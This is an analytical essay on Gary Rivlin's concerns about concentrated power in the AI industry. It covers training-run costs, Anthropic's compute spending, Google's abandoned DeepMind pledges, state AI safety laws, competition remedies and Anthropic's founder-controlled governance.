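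The best argument against Goldstein and Salib comes from their own description of the market. Many followers give their models away, so a leading company can charge high prices only for what the free models can't yet do. Goldstein and Salib imagine a prosperous 2045 in which four AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year but fierce competition leaves them only 1 percent of it as profit. A company with that margin loses money if its costs are slightly more than 1 percent higher than expected. Such a market would be good for customers, but it would also be the race of attrition that Rivlin described, which favors competitors with profits from other businesses. Goldstein and Salib also concede that a company elsewhere in the supply chain might capture the gains, and the chip and cloud industries look more concentrated to them than model development. Fast followers are a good reason to doubt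 that one company will monopolize AI models, but the owners of the data centers could still do very well.

### What a training run costs now

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a statement by its chief science officer (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as one multiplication). These models include some that advanced the frontier, and Kaplan wrote that public estimates of their compute had typically been too high.

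To convert this into a dollar cost, suppose each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40 percent of an H100's theoretical maximum, and rents for $2 an hour.

- 10^26 operations ÷ 4 × 10^14 operations a second = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds
- 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds ÷ 3,600 = about 69 million chip-hours
- 69 million chip-hours × $2 = about $140 million

A company with 30,000 such chips could finish the job in a little over three months. It would cost about $140 million, roughly 1/700 of the $100 billion that Rivlin quoted for one training run. If the chips cost twice as much and did half as much useful work, the cost would be about $560 million, still less than a hundredth of his figure. A well-funded startup could pay that. Inflection raised enough money to pay for two runs at that price and have several hundred million dollars left.

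Anthropic said that it trained most of this year's Claude models with less than 10²⁶ FLOPs, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), but the largest models may well have used more. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, reports Anthropic's clarification that the total includes reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov replied there that "most" allows exceptions, and he suspects that the biggest models, Mythos and Fable, are among them. Fable is the one that competes for first place. Other developers may also need more compute than Anthropic for the same result. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that the company believes it trains more efficiently than its peers (IT之家, 2026).

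The $140 million also leaves out most of what it takes to stay at the frontier. It covers the run that produced the model, but not the researchers, the failed attempts, the experiments that showed how to train it or the work of serving it to customers. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Josh You found that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026. That would pay for about 70 of these runs. It spent $433 million in all of 2023.

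So Rivlin was right that companies would spend their savings, but apparently wrong about where. Anthropic's compute bill has multiplied while most of its models stayed below 10^26 operations. Much of the money must therefore go to inference and experiments, and experiments may be the harder barrier for a newcomer. Tadepalli (2026) explains in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that researchers need compute to test which of their ideas work. In his model, the pace of progress is proportional to research labor to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. A laboratory with equally good researchers but a tenth of the compute would then progress at about 35 percent of its rival's pace. The exponents are one researcher's guess, but under any similar formula the laboratory would fall further behind each year, even if it could easily afford the final training run.

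Kaplan credits better algorithms with most of the recent improvement in models, but he still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year, and OpenAI's about threefold. If Anthropic's spending keeps growing at its current rate, it will pass $100 billion a year in the spring of 2027. That is when Rivlin said $100 billion would be needed, though he thought it would pay for a single model.

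## Why does he fear concentrated power, and what could policy do about it?

Very few organizations can spend $100 billion a year on compute, and Rivlin objects more to the power this concentrates than to its commercial effects. In a Fresh Air interview excerpted in Michigan Public's *'AI Valley' author worries there's 'so much power'*, he said that maybe his biggest fear about AI was "so much power in the hands of few people". He thinks the public worries too much about the robots in films and too little about weapons, surveillance and who controls the technology.

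### Who decides and who gets rich

Rivlin told Digital Disruption that Silicon Valley likes to put "five smart guys" in a room and let them figure things out. He accepts that this works for an app. But AI will affect nearly everybody, and he doesn't want its future to depend on the chief executives of OpenAI and Microsoft, Sam Altman and Satya Nadella, negotiating while a few other people look on.

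He also expects that small group to become extremely rich while "only a little bit" reaches everyone else. But he is hopeful about what AI could do for poor people. By his figures, about 5 billion people have a smartphone and only about a billion have ready access to health care, so a medical adviser or tutor on a phone could help many people. Both predictions could be true, because a cheap tutor can help a student a lot even if its owners keep most of the profit.

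Money also buys political influence. Rivlin said on Fresh Air that for Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg or Jeff Bezos, a few million dollars is a small price for a friend in the White House who will let them do what they want. In 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to test them for dangers and share the results with the government. President Trump rescinded the order soon after taking office in January 2025. This fits Rivlin's account, but it doesn't prove that donations bought the decision.

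His last worry is that rivalry undermines safety. He told TWiT that the big companies do care about safety but care much more about profits and beating one another, and that people now use "we have to beat China" to end any argument over rules. He suspects that accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible, mostly want to get rich without interference. That may be true of many of them, but their motives don't determine whether a strict American rule would let Chinese developers get ahead.

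### Google's promises to DeepMind

Rivlin's main example of profit taking priority over safety is DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014 for $650 million. Its founders turned down a higher offer from Facebook because they didn't trust it with AI. They made Google agree never to use DeepMind's AI for military purposes or state surveillance, and to create an independent ethics board.

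In his written summary of the book, Rivlin says that at the start of 2025 Google announced it had dropped the ban and discontinued the board. He is wrong about when the board ended. He told TWiT himself that it met once before Google disbanded it, and independent oversight had clearly failed by 2021. That spring DeepMind lost a long negotiation for more autonomy, according to Invezz's *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind* (2021), which relays a Wall Street Journal story. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, told employees that an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review their work. (A separate board for the whole of Google lasted barely more than a week in 2019, as Piper (2019), in *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry*, reported.)

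Rivlin gives the right date for the military ban but merges two promises. One was a condition of DeepMind's sale to Google, and the other was a public pledge that Google made in 2018, four years after the sale, and removed on February 4, 2025. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, made the pledge after employees protested against a Pentagon project to help weapons systems identify targets. Hassabis, whose company had insisted on the original condition, co-wrote the blog post explaining the pledge's removal, which cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership". The removal gives Rivlin a very clear example of a company giving up a safeguard because of a race.

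Google has since gone further, announcing a classified AI contract with the Pentagon in April 2026, according to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026). Sofia Liguori, the engineer who resigned, was also disturbed by Project Nimbus, an older contract under which Google supplies AI tools to Israel's military. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner describes trying and failing to stop the Pentagon deal from inside the company. Google was one of eight companies in the agreements the Pentagon announced on May 1, according to *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (EconoTimes, 2026). With seven other suppliers, a refusal by Google would probably have made little difference to the Pentagon.

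Hassabis no longer has much trust in boards. The forum post *williamkiely's shortform* quotes him from *The Infinity Machine*, Mallaby's book about DeepMind, as doubting that such a board would "do the right thing when it came to the crunch". He may be justifying the outcome of a negotiation he lost, but the history supports him, because after the sale the founders had no practical way to make Google keep its word.

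### The rules he wants

Rivlin calls himself a "bloomer", Reid Hoffman's word for someone who is hopeful about AI but wants safeguards, unlike a "zoomer", who wants no restraint. Rivlin doesn't want the government to micromanage developers, and he thought Biden's order was light enough to be reasonable.

Rivlin told Digital Disruption that in 2023 he would have been optimistic about regulation. That spring Altman told the Senate that AI needed a regulator like the one that oversees nuclear power, and Senator Chuck Schumer held a series of meetings to teach his colleagues about the technology. This looked like progress because Congress, by Rivlin's account, had taken 20 years to hold its first hearing on social media. Competition between companies then took priority, and Washington moved on to other arguments.

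Rivlin still thinks OpenAI did the public a favor by releasing ChatGPT while it was too weak to do much harm. He hoped people could learn to make AI safe before it became more powerful, just as engineers and regulators learned to make propeller planes safe before they had to deal with jets. Because models have since become far more capable, much of that head start is gone.

He also wants linguists and other specialists involved alongside computer scientists, with more women and more people from outside the United States. He doesn't explain what power they would have. By his account, DeepMind's ethics board included Hoffman and Musk and still met only once. A more varied board would have known more about whom AI might hurt, but Google could have ignored it just as easily unless it had the power to delay or stop a product.

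Rivlin insists most on keeping humans involved in consequential decisions. He fears autonomous weapons, doesn't want AI to decide whom a company hires, and would like doctors to use AI to check their reading of a mammogram rather than rely on it alone. He argues that chatbots know a lot but understand nothing and lack common sense. That description is less accurate now, but his recommendation doesn't depend on it. People will give more important work to a more capable system, so its mistakes can do more damage, and somebody has to be accountable for them.

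His case for regulation is partly commercial. He told TWiT that railroads in the 19th century were a "wild, wild west" without proper crossings, and people died. The government then set standards, passengers came to trust the trains, and the industry took off. He thinks accelerationists are short-sighted, because people won't pay for AI that frightens them.

Railroads grew enormously while they were still dangerous. Congress didn't require air brakes and automatic couplers on American trains until 1893, when the country already had more than 150,000 miles of track. Chatbots have grown in the same way. In *The Valley Is Terrified of AI*, Battelle (2026) put OpenAI at close to a billion monthly users that July, even though polls Rivlin cited in 2025 showed that most Americans were afraid of AI. Fear evidently doesn't stop people from using a free chatbot. It may matter more when a company wants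 them to give an AI agent access to their bank account, the kind of product Rivlin had in mind when he talked about trust.

### Would more competitors make AI safer?

Rivlin roots for startups and hoped AI would produce a new set of major companies. He also blames competition for the neglect of safety. If he is right, the newcomers he hoped for could make that neglect worse.

Rivlin's history of the race shows the problem. Google held its chatbots back until the release of ChatGPT gave it a reason to hurry. Rivlin compares that release to a starter's pistol.

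Having more developers also makes it more likely that one of them will be careless. Suppose each has a 10 percent chance of releasing something dangerous in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so is 27 percent with three developers and 65 percent with ten. Competition would probably raise each developer's 10 percent risk as well.

But a single developer would be dangerous in other ways. Customers would have nowhere else to go if it lowered its standards, and researchers who objected to its conduct couldn't take their skills to a competitor. A government that relied on it would struggle to punish it. Outsiders would have trouble judging its safety work with nothing to compare it to. The present market may combine the dangers of a race with those of concentrated power, since it has only three or four leading companies.

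Rivlin doesn't really address how his fear that big tech will dominate fits with his fear that competition will push safety aside. On TWiT he moved from the first to the second as if it were just a detail of the first. His support for regulation offers much of an answer, though. If every company has to test a model before releasing it, none of them falls behind by testing, and the number of competitors matters less. This only works if the rule covers every serious competitor. An American law can cover Google and OpenAI but not a laboratory in China, unless the two governments agree on something similar.

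### Sharing data and opening access to models

Rivlin discusses one competition remedy in some detail. In August 2024 a federal judge, Amit Mehta, ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. When Rivlin spoke to Digital Disruption in mid-2025, the court was considering remedies, and he thought it was right to focus on Google's data. In September 2025 Mehta ordered Google to share parts of its search index, and some data on how people use search, with qualified competitors. He declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser. Google appealed in January 2026 and asked to delay the data sharing in the meantime.

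The order could help a company that wants its chatbot to find current information on the web, but it is unlikely to do much for one that can't afford to train a frontier model, because search data was never the main obstacle. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026), an address to a European Parliament event, lists compute and the models themselves as bottlenecks alongside data, and calls for open access to all three. It says that three companies control roughly two-thirds of the world's cloud computing. Equal access would stop a cloud company from favoring its own AI products, but a startup that paid the same price as everyone else would still need billions of dollars.

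*To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026) proposes a rule for companies that build products on other companies' models. These customers paid more than $37 billion for access in 2025, and most of the startups among them depend on Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, which also sell competing products. In mid-2025, Anthropic cut off the coding startup Windsurf's access to Claude after reports that OpenAI might buy it. An Anthropic co-founder said it would be "odd" to sell Claude to a company that was joining a rival.

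Under the proposed rule, a provider couldn't unjustly discriminate on price, speed or quality, cut off a customer for competing with it, or use a customer's data to copy its product. Ramzanali and Wheeler point out that the law once required railroads to serve customers without discrimination. Rivlin draws a different lesson from the railroads. The hard part of the rule is deciding what counts as unjust, because a provider must be able to cut off a customer who uses its model to build weapons, and it can't give everyone as much compute as they want when compute is scarce.

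In May 2026 their rule was still a proposal, which they want Congress or the states to enact. They note that the European Commission had recently decided not to extend its Digital Markets Act, which has similar rules for large platforms, to generative AI. Their rule would help a company like Windsurf a lot, but would do very little for one like Inflection. It assumes that a few companies will build the best models, and is meant to limit what they can do with that position.

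### Public ownership

*If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, by Schneier and Sanders, made a much more radical proposal in August 2026. Under their plan, the government would take over the two companies and divide them if investors abandoned them. Public laboratories overseen by Congress would develop the models, and public utilities would run the data centers, much as some cities run their own water supply. Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already have public AI laboratories, though on a much smaller scale.

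Schneier and Sanders want scientific cooperation to replace competing training runs. That would address Rivlin's worry about rivalry, at least between those two companies, but it wouldn't change Google or the Chinese developers. It would also move power to the government instead of spreading it out. Someone who fears that technology executives have bought a friend in the White House has little reason to want the White House in charge of their models. The condition also hasn't been met, as Anthropic's public offering in November showed.

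### Do safety rules protect the biggest companies?

Critics of regulation often say that it helps the companies it is supposed to restrain, because they can most easily afford lawyers and audits. A law that costs $5 million a year to comply with would take 1 percent of revenue from a company with $500 million in revenue, but half from a company with $10 million. If the critics are right, the guardrails Rivlin argues for would undermine his hopes for startups.

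Recent state laws exempt smaller companies to avoid this. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, will require frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, according to a November 2026 article in The Paypers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its strictest requirements only to companies above the same revenue threshold.

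These thresholds answer most of the objection, but they create gaps. A company like Inflection, with plenty of money from investors but almost no revenue, could build a powerful model and escape New York's requirements. California's law applies only to developers that have trained, or intend to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. DeepSeek's V3 outperformed GPT-4 with far fewer operations. As training becomes more efficient, a threshold based on compute will miss a growing number of capable models.

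### When the newcomers hold the power

By the middle of 2026, some incumbents were giving warnings similar to Rivlin's. Zuckerberg asked in *The Wall Street Journal* that July whether a few institutions would control AI or it would empower everyone. Nadella had recently given a similar warning about Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Battelle, a longtime writer on the technology industry, thinks both men are afraid of losing their customers. He is probably right, since Meta and Microsoft have spent two decades building the kind of control they now object to. Their warnings can still be accurate despite the self-interest, however, and two of the three companies Nadella named, OpenAI and Anthropic, are newcomers.

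When asked on TWiT whom he trusted in AI, Rivlin said the simple answer would be startups, but added that Altman was as much a creature of Silicon Valley as the heads of Google and Meta. He said Amodei was probably the most responsible.

Anthropic has since given a few people lasting control of the company, according to Fortune's October 2026 report on its stock market filing. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock, elects a majority of the board. Amodei and the six other co-founders hold, through their own holding company, a single special share that carries 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything else. They have each pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, but they will keep that vote when they do. Their control ends only if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days.

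This is much stronger protection than DeepMind's founders got from Google. Shareholders who want faster growth can't force Anthropic to abandon a safety policy, or to adopt one the founders oppose, because even voting together they have only 49.9 percent. But this leaves control with seven co-founders and a handful of trustees, not many more people than the "five smart guys" Rivlin complained about. Investors who come to disagree with his opinion of Amodei can sell their shares but can't outvote the founders.
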